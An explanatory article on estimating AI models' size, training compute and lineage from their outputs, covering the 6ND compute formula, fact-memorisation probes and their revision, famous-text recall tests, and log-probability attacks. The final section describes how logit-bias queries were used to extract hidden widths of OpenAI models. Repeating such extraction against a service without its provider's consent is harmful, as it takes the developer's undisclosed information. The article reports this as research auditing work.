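# Inferring a model's training scale and origin from its outputs

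## What a model's outputs can and cannot show

The developer of an AI model knows how large it is, how much computation went into training it, which data it learned from, and whether it builds on somebody else's model. People outside the company often know none of this, and many of them can only send the model inputs and examine its outputs. Researchers call this black-box access, meaning that the investigator sees neither the model's internal numbers nor the records of its training. Inferring a model's scale and origin means working out these facts from its outputs.

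Rival developers want to know how much a competitor spent and whether the competitor copied them. Authors and publishers want to know whether a company trained on their work. Regulators have to decide which models fall under their rules, and governments that signed a treaty on AI would need to check each other's declarations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical black-box investigator as an outside regulator or an incident team that arrives after something has gone wrong. These investigators seldom choose their level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that third-party access depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to queries through an API, the channel by which one program sends requests to another.

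### How developers make a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts.

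Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text while an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the correct token more probable. Developers then fine-tune the resulting base model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Most now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining to make separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to match their outputs. The finished model's outputs reflect the combined effects of all these stages.

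A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that a gating function sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model therefore has two sizes, its total parameter count and the number active for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, has 47 billion parameters in total but uses about 13 billion for any one token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that the computation needed depends on the active parameters, while the amount of knowledge the model can store depends on the total. Methods that measure stored facts and methods that measure speed may therefore give different sizes for the same model, and both may be right.

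### The estimate of training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that a developer used to train a model. For language models the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks the scale of AI systems, shows where the six comes from. Running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Two and four make six.

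DeepSeek has published both inputs for its larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 49 billion active parameters, out of 1.6 trillion in total, and 33 trillion tokens of pretraining. The estimate is

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using the total parameter count by mistake would give about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 33 times too high. An error this large matters wherever a law sets a threshold in FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers this same formula for large dense models.

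With the right inputs, the shorthand is fairly accurate, but it leaves out part of the computation in attention, the operation by which a model relates the tokens of a text to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, ignored attention because it typically took less than 10% of the compute. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gave 1.12 to 1.20 times the shorthand estimate for three Llama 2 models. Some developers don't use the shorthand. *Apertus* (2025) used a script that adds up the major operations, which gave 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its 70-billion-parameter open model.

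Compute for reinforcement learning has to be counted separately. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each attempt, another through a reference model, and the usual six operations per parameter for the update. If the reference model is the same size, the total is about ten operations per parameter for every token generated. The figure above for DeepSeek-V4-Pro covers only pretraining, so its total training compute is higher.

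These corrections are small compared with the difficulty of finding N and D, which the formula needs and a model's answers don't directly provide to an outsider. If a model gives its own size, the figure comes from its training data or instructions, or is made up. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the group's database of models, attaches a 90% confidence range to each estimate. The range is a factor of 3 either way where developers have published the details, and a factor of 31 where, as with GPT-4, the estimate rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported quantities.

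Even an exact measurement of a model's size would not show how much compute its training used. A table in *UberWeb* (2026) includes two models with 8 billion parameters. DatologyAI trained its model on 1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, while Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 36 times as much compute.

### What the investigator can see

Black-box access comes in several grades, and the methods for inferring scale and origin depend heavily on which one the investigator has.

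The narrowest form of access is text alone, where the tester submits prompts and reads the replies but cannot see token probabilities. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses only this form of access. Only the text counts as output in the strict sense, and it depends on the provider's hidden instructions and settings for choosing tokens as well as the model's parameters.

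Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the token it chose and to a few runners-up. A log-probability of −0.1, for example, corresponds to a probability of about 90%. These values show how close the runners-up were to the chosen token, which the text alone does not. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning by repeatedly sending models the single letter "x" and averaging the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) worked out the number format a model uses internally from one request.

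Because log-probabilities reveal so much, the usual taxonomies class them as grey-box access, a limited view of the system's inner workings, rather than as plain output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) both do this. Taxonomies disagree about a model's visible chain of thought, the working it writes before an answer. Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box material, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* counts it as grey-box.

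Access to log-probabilities is also patchy. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned between 5 and 20 of them. Among the large closed developers, according to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Anthropic has never provided any, OpenAI stopped with its GPT-5 models, and Google returns the top 20. Posts on developer forums support this account of OpenAI but contradict the account of Google for newer models. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message, to be expected across the GPT-5 series, saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, though the older 2.5 Flash still did. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold log-probabilities, according to the O'Reilly article,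 because the more an interface returns, the easier it is to train a copy of the model. Methods that need log-probabilities therefore work most reliably on open models, but the developers of those models have often published the size already.

Response time is a side channel, meaning information that leaks from how a system runs. Carlini and Nasr (2024) point out in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that larger models are slower, so response time carries some information about size. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used the speed-up from storing earlier prompts to find evidence about the undisclosed architecture of an OpenAI model. But response time also depends on the chips, the software and the queue of other users' requests, none of which an investigator with black-box access can see.

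### Six separate questions

Public arguments about where a model came from tend to run together several questions that need different evidence.

- How large is the model? The answer is a parameter count, or two counts for a mixture-of-experts model.
- How much compute trained it? The answer is a number of operations, and it depends on the quantity of training data as well as on size.
- What data did it see? Membership inference tests this for a given text, by asking whether that text was in the training data.
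- Which known model is it? A service may advertise one model and run another, and the investigator then compares the unknown model with a list of candidates.
- Whose weights does it descend from? A derived model is one whose developer made its weights by modifying another model's weights, for example by fine-tuning.
- Whose outputs was it trained on? Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

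People most often confuse descent with distillation, because both can look like copying. A developer needs the original model's weights to make a derived model, which normally keeps most of the original's structure. Distillation requires only the teacher's answers, and the student can have any size or design. Neither practice is improper in itself. DeepSeek used both when it derived specialist models from its own base model and then used them as teachers for its final model.

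Two models could give similar outputs even if they differ greatly in scale and origin. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 billion parameters on a large collection of answers from a much bigger model. A second company, with no connection to the first or to the bigger model, trains a model with 1.6 trillion parameters from scratch on text that people wrote. An examiner gives both models the same thousand exam questions, and their answers agree on nearly all of them.

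The examiner has learned something about what both models can do on that exam, but cannot tell from the answer sheets that one model has 200 times the parameters of the other, that one took far more compute, or that the small model had a teacher. The examiner would also be wrong to conclude from the agreement that the two models are related. Neither descends from the other or learned from it, and they agree because exam questions have right answers. To tell the two histories apart, the examiner needs inputs on which they would lead to different outputs. These might be questions about an obscure fact that the small model had no room to store, or questions that bring out an odd mistake it learned from its teacher.

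Models of very different sizes can perform about equally well. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the base version of a new model roughly matched the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in world knowledge, reasoning and coding. The new model has 552 billion parameters in its main network, about a third as many as V4-Pro. It has 16 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so the 6ND estimate of its training compute is 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the figure for V4-Pro. Anyone who inferred the new model's size from those scores, using V4-Pro as the reference, would have overestimated it by a factor of about three.

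Scores still carry some information about scale when the models share a training recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, in the earlier generation, the smaller Flash model achieved reasoning results comparable to Pro's when allowed to reason for longer, but scored lower on knowledge tests. The company attributes the lower knowledge scores to Flash's smaller size.

### How to read a test's error rates

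Most of the methods end in a test that gives a verdict or a score, and researchers describe the test's quality with a few standard measures. Suppose investigators test 1,000 models for distillation from a certain teacher, and 100 of them were actually distilled from it. The test flags 90 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900.

The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the test wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Recall is the share of true cases that it catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 90 of 135, or 67%. AUC (area under the curve) applies to tests that produce a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

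Chauvin and colleagues used AUC to compare tests for detecting when a provider has altered a model. Across 290 altered versions of five small open models, their log-probability test reached 0.915, and an established test that uses only the generated text reached 0.670. They put the price of running the tests hourly for a year at 14 cents for the first and $146 for the second. But AUC summarizes a test's performance over every possible cut-off for flagging a model. Anyone making an accusation has to pick one, and a test with a high AUC can still flag too many unaltered models at that cut-off.

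## Estimating parameter count from what a model has memorised

A language model cannot derive the founding year of a small college from anything else it has learned, so a model that reliably outputs the year must have stored it in its parameters. Each parameter can hold only a few bits of information. A model that reproduces very obscure facts has probably also stored the far larger number of better-known ones. An investigator can therefore try to estimate the minimum number of parameters the model needs by testing it on a sample of obscure facts.

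*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this reasoning to estimate the sizes of closed models. The first version, from April 2026, drew attention for its estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Li has since revised the method, and the estimate is now about half that.

### Does memory limit size?

General knowledge narrows down a college's founding year somewhat. If the college could have opened at any time between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 candidate years, and identifying the right one takes about 9 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Better reasoning cannot reduce this by much. The inference would fail if the service looked up the answer on the web, but Li thinks hidden search is unlikely because no model answered more than about 28% of the hardest questions correctly.

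How much a parameter can hold is a matter for experiment. Researchers measure it with invented biographies, because they then know exactly how much information the training data contain. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, trained small models on fictitious people with six random attributes, such as birth date, university and employer, and computed

capacity = K × [(log₂ K₀ − L₁) + (log₂ S₀ − L₂)] / P

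Here K is the number of people, K₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes and P the parameter count. L₁ and L₂ are the model's losses on the names and the attributes, which measure its remaining uncertainty in bits. A model that has learned nothing has losses equal to the two logarithms, so its capacity is zero.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who introduced this test, found that a model stores about 2 bits per parameter when it has seen each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it has seen each fact 100 times. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) recount these results in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, along with a later estimate of about 3.6 bits from training on random sequences. The usual range of 2 to 4 bits therefore assumes thorough training, and a model sees obscure facts least often.

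Two models with the same number of parameters can also remember very different amounts because their weights differ in numerical precision. Developers often round a finished model's weights to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Rounding to 8 bits hardly affects capacity, but rounding to 4 bits lowers it to roughly 0.7 bits per parameter, according to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), which summarises Allen-Zhu's work. Training at low precision can reduce capacity further. Paudel and Sheshappanavar restricted most weights to three possible values and found that their largest models, with 50 million parameters, kept only 6% of the capacity of identical models trained at 16 bits. A different training schedule more than quadrupled what these models kept. Ordinary quality measures barely reflect such losses. At 25 million parameters, capacity was 11 times lower, but perplexity, a measure of prediction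 error, was only 1.6 times higher.

Basareh and colleagues dispute the idea that a model's storage grows in proportion to its size. They trained tiny one-layer models on 11 sets of random facts, ranging from 45 to 49,920 facts, and searched for the smallest width (how many numbers the model uses to represent a token) at which a model could memorize each set completely. The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the proportional results of earlier studies to short training and limited tuning.

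This finding undermines size estimates less than it might seem to. It concerns the parameters outside the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In these experiments the vocabulary and the table grew with the number of facts, so the total parameter count grew much faster than the width. Storage density also has a physical limit, since a 16-bit weight cannot store more than 16 bits. The models also saw each fact up to 40,000 times, which no developer could arrange for every obscure fact, such as the founding date of a small college. However, the experiments do show that bits per parameter depend on how a developer trains the model. If a closed developer has found a way to store facts more densely than the makers of open models, any method that calibrates on open models will overestimate the size of that developer's models.

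Counting bits would not give a useful estimate of parameter count, even with a firm figure for how many bits each parameter can store. Li's test has 1,400 questions. At 9 bits each, the answers come to 12,600 bits, which would fit in 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter, and every language model has more than that. To estimate billions of parameters from a sample of answers, Li has to assume that models learn facts roughly in order of how often the training text states them, and that different developers' training texts are similar enough for scores to be comparable.

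The second assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They fitted the results of 16 dense models to

quality = σ(α·log₁₀ P + β·log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the parameter count, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality across four model families, and 74% to 94% within single families. Size and frequency add up inside the formula, so a developer who trains on more text about a subject gets the same improvement in recall as one who builds a larger model. The better fit within families also suggests that developers differ in ways that neither variable captures.

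### How Incompressible Knowledge Probes work

Of the 1,400 questions Li assembled, GPT-5 wrote 401, nearly all of them easy, because a model cannot write questions about facts it hasn't memorised. Another 557 came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A further 345 ask for a named computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. The remaining 97 are supplementary, many of them written by hand.

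Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six landmark models of increasing size. Each question goes into the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly. Questions that none of the six answers correctly go into tier 7. Li discarded about 15% of the candidates because a smaller landmark answered them correctly and a larger one didn't, which usually means that the question is ambiguous.

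| Tier | Landmark model | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | In what year was Hunan Normal University founded? |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | In what year was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | In what year was the town of Eliot in York County, Maine founded? |
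| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, undisclosed | In what year was Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
| 7 | None | In what country is the mountain Tadekho Hill located? |

Li put questions in tier 6 because Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer them, which is why it scores 94% on that tier. The revised paper therefore leaves the Gemini 3 models out of its main table of size estimates.

Another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the answers. A correct answer earns one point, and a researcher question can earn half a point for the right field without a supporting detail. In the revised version, wrong answers and refusals both earn nothing. The model's score A is the average of its seven tier averages. Li then fits a straight line to open models, whose sizes are public:

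A = α·log₁₀(N) + β

N is the total parameter count in billions. For 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, α is 0.159 and β is 0.242, so each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. R² is 0.910, which means that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li turns the equation around:

N = 10^((A − β)/α)

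GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 and dividing by 0.159 gives about 3.67, and 10 to the power of 3.67 is about 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion parameters. Because the score is in the exponent, a score five percentage points higher or lower would double or halve the estimate.

To measure the error, Li left out one open model at a time, refitted the line to the other 92 and predicted the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The prediction was within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%. A band that should contain the true size 90% of the time extends a factor of about 3.2 either side of the estimate, or from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

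Some individual errors were much larger. The method estimated about 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that Nvidia had trained further, and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. The band for GPT-5.5 is probably too narrow as well. Li had very few open models of a trillion parameters or more to calibrate on, and none above 1.6 trillion, so the estimate assumes that the line stays straight at sizes where nobody has checked it.

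### The critique and the revision

The first version deducted a full point for each wrong answer to discourage guessing. Two outside researchers reran Li's code and found that it raised any negative tier average to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Small models guess freely on hard questions, so the floor at zero cancelled their penalties and lifted their scores relative to those of large models. This made the fitted line flatter, so a high score corresponded to a larger estimated size.

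The researchers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong. The share was 25% among questions about computer scientists, mostly because several people had the same name. Removing both the floor and the flagged questions lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion.

That lower figure isn't a better measurement, because removing the floor reduced R² from 0.917 to 0.815 and widened the 90% band from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7 in either direction. The researchers said they were quite uncertain about GPT-5.5's true size and took the lower figure as evidence that the estimates depend on scoring choices.

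Li agreed and replied with results for different penalties, with and without the floor, using either all open models or only mixture-of-experts models as the reference. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li wrote that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models, and that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days without outside review.

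The revised paper drops the penalty, so tier averages cannot be negative and the dispute over the floor no longer matters. Li chose this rule because it leaves nothing to tune, although a quarter-point penalty with the floor fits the open models slightly better (R² 0.936). That alternative puts GPT-5.5 at 4.1 trillion parameters.

For other models the choice matters more, because developers train their models to handle ignorance differently. GPT-4.1 almost never admits that it doesn't know, while Claude models often decline to answer. Without a penalty, the estimates are 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 538 billion, about a quarter as many, for Claude Opus 4.7. With a penalty of one point, both estimates are 1.2 trillion. Both scoring methods fit the open models well, so the fit cannot show which estimates are closer to the truth.

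The estimate for GPT-5.5 also changed for reasons unrelated to the penalty. Without the penalty, it was 7.6 trillion parameters in Li's reply and 4.7 trillion in the revised paper. The paper reports that removing the ambiguous questions changed individual frontier estimates by less than 5%, so other differences between the versions must have caused most of the drop.

### Refusals and reasoning

Without the penalty, the score no longer distinguishes a model that lacks a fact from one that declines to give it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On tier 5, the older model declined to answer 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. Li attributes most of the 21.5-point gap in scores to refusals. That explanation is likelier than a reduction in size, which would have to be more than 20-fold to account for the whole gap, but a test of this kind cannot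 prove that the newer model still holds the facts.

The same thing seems to have happened within the Claude Opus line. With extended reasoning off, the estimates fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 to 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8, while the models refuse more and more often. Li treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

Letting a model reason before it answers can also change the result. Across 30 models that Li tested both ways, reasoning added 2.3 points on average, but the effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.3. The largest gain, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, corresponds to a twelvefold difference in estimated size for the same weights. Reasoning cannot add facts to the weights, so it probably helps the model retrieve facts it already has or changes how willing it is to answer.

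### What survived the criticism

On most benchmarks, newer models do better than older ones of the same size, so a calibration based on last year's models would overestimate the size of this year's. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. Developers' published scores on such tests are therefore poor guides to size. R² was 0.52 for GPQA Diamond, compared with 0.90 for Li's questions on the same models.

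Recall of obscure facts shows no such trend. In the first version of the paper, scores at a given size changed by −0.10 percentage points a month. When the researchers refitted the data with separate terms for each developer and each model family, the trend always stayed within 0.4 points of zero. In the revised version, which covers 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the change was +0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to +0.33. If factual recall had improved as fast as general capability per parameter, the change would have been about +1.29 points a month.

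Because the trend is flat, an older open model can be used to estimate the size of a newer one. Closed models may not follow the same trend, however. A developer might filter trivia out of the training data because users can look it up, which would make the model appear smaller than it is.

The results on mixture-of-experts models are also fairly solid, and they support the rule of thumb that stored knowledge depends on total rather than active parameters. In Li's data, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores among 41 such models, and active parameters explain 41%. *Saying, Not Knowing* cites a similar result from the experiments with invented biographies, in which a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but a dense model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much.

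The difference between 67% and 41% overstates the practical advantage. The two outside researchers pointed out that the active counts of these models are close together, mostly between 10 and 40 billion, which lowers R² whatever the true relationship. In the first version, the median error was 1.49 for predictions from total parameters and 1.69 for predictions from active parameters. So a memory test gives information mainly about total size, and little about the active size used in the formula for training compute.

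### Testing memory of famous texts

Nikolić avoids the problem of obscure facts by measuring how often a model can supply the next word of a fragment from 37 famous texts, including the Bible, *Hamlet* and the United States Constitution. Developers may differ in how much they train on lists of museums, but nearly all of them train on these texts.

The fragments come in six lengths, from 4 to 24 tokens, and each text is sampled at 100 random positions per length. Nikolić gives the model each fragment in five differently worded prompts and counts it as correct if any of the five produces the right word. He also runs the test on four obscure recent works and subtracts those results to get a second set of scores, which separates memory of a text from general skill at predicting English. The full test takes 123,000 prompts and yields 444 numbers for each model.

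To reduce these to a single number, he uses principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combination of measurements on which the models differ most. He calls the result z and fits it to the sizes of 19 dense open models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters:

size in billions ≈ 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

R² is 0.95. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, all 19 predictions were within a factor of 2.

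A separate test compares two models directly. For each text, Nikolić averages the difference in accuracy over the six lengths, which gives 37 differences. He treats each text as a single unit because a model that saw *Moby Dick* unusually often will do well on it at every length. If neither model had an advantage, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so he flips the signs in many combinations and checks how rarely the total is as large as the observed one. Over all 342 ordered pairs of the dense models, the test was correct in 91% of the cases where it judged one model to be larger, and it detected 87% of the pairs where one model was in fact larger.

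Nikolić does not trust the size formula for mixture-of-experts models, so he halves its estimate, compares the result with the size of the largest dense model that the unknown model beats in the pairwise test, and reports the higher of the two as a lower bound. The bound was below the true size for each of 16 open mixture-of-experts models. It was 86% of the true size for WizardLM-2 8x22B but only 11% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters and a bound of 111 billion.

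The bound held for all sixteen models, which is encouraging, but even if they were a random sample, this result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%. Nikolić argues that the bound should hold in principle, because a model that uses part of its parameters cannot remember more than a dense model that uses all of them. WizardLM casts some doubt on this argument. Its estimate before halving was 302 billion parameters, well above the true 176 billion, so the bound held only because halving provided a safety margin.

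The assumption that all models have seen the famous texts equally often has only indirect support. Nikolić ranked the texts by how well each model predicted them and found that the rankings were largely the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.91, against 0.43 for the obscure works. This shows that the same texts are easy for every model to predict, but not that every model trained on the same number of copies. A developer who removed duplicates more strictly would weaken its model's memory of all 37 texts without changing their order. A model trained to avoid reciting books would also appear smaller than it is, and Nikolić does not claim that the method can withstand deliberate concealment.

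### The two methods on the same models

Both methods cover three well-known closed models. The "dense equivalent" is the size Nikolić's formula gives before halving.

| Model | Nikolić: lower bound | Nikolić: dense equivalent | Li: estimate | Li: 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 122 billion | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 163 billion | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion |
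| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 866 billion | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion |

The estimate is ten times the lower bound for GPT-5.4 and twenty times for GPT-4.1. The estimates and bounds are consistent, because a lower bound only rules out smaller sizes. A model with 1.1 trillion parameters satisfies a lower bound of 111 billion, and MiMo-V2-Pro, which received that same bound, has nine times as many parameters. Nikolić's pairwise test also cannot produce a bound above 405 billion, the size of the largest dense model he had for comparison.

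For the 16 open models, the bound was between 11% and 86% of the true size. If the same is true of GPT-4.1, it has between about 130 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Li's band begins at 677 billion, so the two ranges overlap from 677 billion to 1 trillion, well below Li's central estimate. For GPT-5.4, they overlap from 334 billion to 1 trillion. For Claude Opus 4.6, they overlap from about 500 billion to 3.9 trillion, which hardly narrows the estimate. These ranges depend on the assumption that closed models resemble the 16 open ones, and Nikolić warns that no fixed multiplier connects his bounds to true sizes.

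The order of the models is harder to reconcile. Li's central estimates make GPT-4.1 larger than Claude Opus 4.6, but by Nikolić's formula Claude Opus 4.6 resembles a dense model seven times the size of GPT-4.1. Li's rule favors GPT-4.1 because it guesses when Claude declines to answer, which could explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI might also have trained its models on fewer copies of the classics or taught them not to recite text, or GPT-4.1 might use a very small share of its parameters at a time. Outsiders cannot separate these explanations using the outputs of the two tests.

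The methods also disagree about changes between generations. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 7 points lower than Claude 3.5 Haiku on Li's questions, which would suggest it is the smaller model. Nikolić's lower bound instead rose from 35 to 49 billion parameters. Refusals to answer trivia affect only Li's test, so Nikolić's result is easier to believe for this pair.

### Checks against disclosed sizes

Developers of closed models seldom disclose sizes that could test these estimates. However, Elon Musk told investors that xAI's Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. This implies 3 trillion for each of the earlier models. Li's revised estimates are 2.1 trillion for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4, too low by factors of about 1.4 and 1.5. Errors of this size are typical of the method on open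 models, and the bands around both estimates contain 3 trillion.

The check is encouraging because 3 trillion parameters exceeds the size of the largest model Li used for calibration. But it is also lenient, since each band covers a tenfold range, and two models of the same size from the same developer amount to little more than one test. Nikolić's study did not include any Grok models.

Further tests should become easier to run but harder to interpret. Li has released the questions, and Stanford AIMS's *IKP*, an entry in a university database of AI tests, gives individual models' answers to each one. Later models could be trained on this public material and would then score higher without being larger. Li suggests replacing the questions with new ones drawn from the same databases, which takes a few hours of computing. Anyone who does so also has to retest the open models, because the line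 that converts scores into sizes holds only for the questions used to fit it.

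## Estimating parameter count from token probabilities and response times

Memory tests estimate a model's size from the facts it can reproduce, so their estimates depend on assumptions about its training data. Log-probabilities and response times depend more directly on how the developer built the model. In 2024, researchers used log-probabilities to measure one dimension of several OpenAI models exactly, and OpenAI confirmed their results. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make such measurements harder.

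### How log-probabilities reveal a model's width

A language model represents each token it processes as a list of d numbers, called a hidden vector. The number d is the model's width. To predict the next token, the last layer multiplies the final hidden vector h by a matrix W, which gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W × h

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The first Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Because a few thousand numbers determine all 32,000 logits, the logits cannot vary independently. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck.

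Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words. Its last layer turns the hidden vector (h₁, h₂) into these logits: h₁ for "cat", h₂ for "dog", h₁ + h₂ for "fish" and 2h₁ − h₂ for "bird". Three prompts might give the following results.

| Prompt | Hidden vector | cat | dog | fish | bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

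An outsider sees the logits but not the hidden vectors. The third row of logits is the sum of the first two, and any further prompt would also give a combination of those two rows. Only two rows are therefore independent, so the width is 2.

Real interfaces return log-probabilities, which equal the logits minus a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. Subtracting one token's value from the others removes the constant. If we subtract the value for "cat", the rows become (−2, 1, 2), (1, 2, −1) and (−1, 3, 1), and the third is still the sum of the first two.

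Rounding errors in a real model prevent any row from being an exact combination of the others. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in which the rows vary and ranks them by the amount of variation. The variation drops sharply after the first d directions, and the rest is rounding error.

### The measurements of 2024

Two groups published this method in March 2024. Both used an API feature called logit bias, which lets users add a number to the logits of chosen tokens, usually to block or encourage certain words. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. A tester could add a large bias to four unlikely tokens so that they appeared on that list with the token that was normally most likely, then subtract the bias to recover their original scores. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 requests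 per prompt, but a tester who wants only the width can stop after slightly more than d tokens.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) measured the widths of five OpenAI models with the company's permission. It found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

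The method estimated the width of six open models and was correct to within one dimension for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it estimated 757, but the actual width is 768. Carlini and colleagues traced the difference to the model itself, which in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs for less than $1,000 and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would have added false dimensions. The blog post *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* gives about even odds to 4,608, which is a convenient size for Nvidia's A100 chips. That number is within the measured range, whereas 4,096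 requires about 500 corrupted outputs. OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the version tested. If OpenAI kept to that schedule, the test can no longer be repeated.

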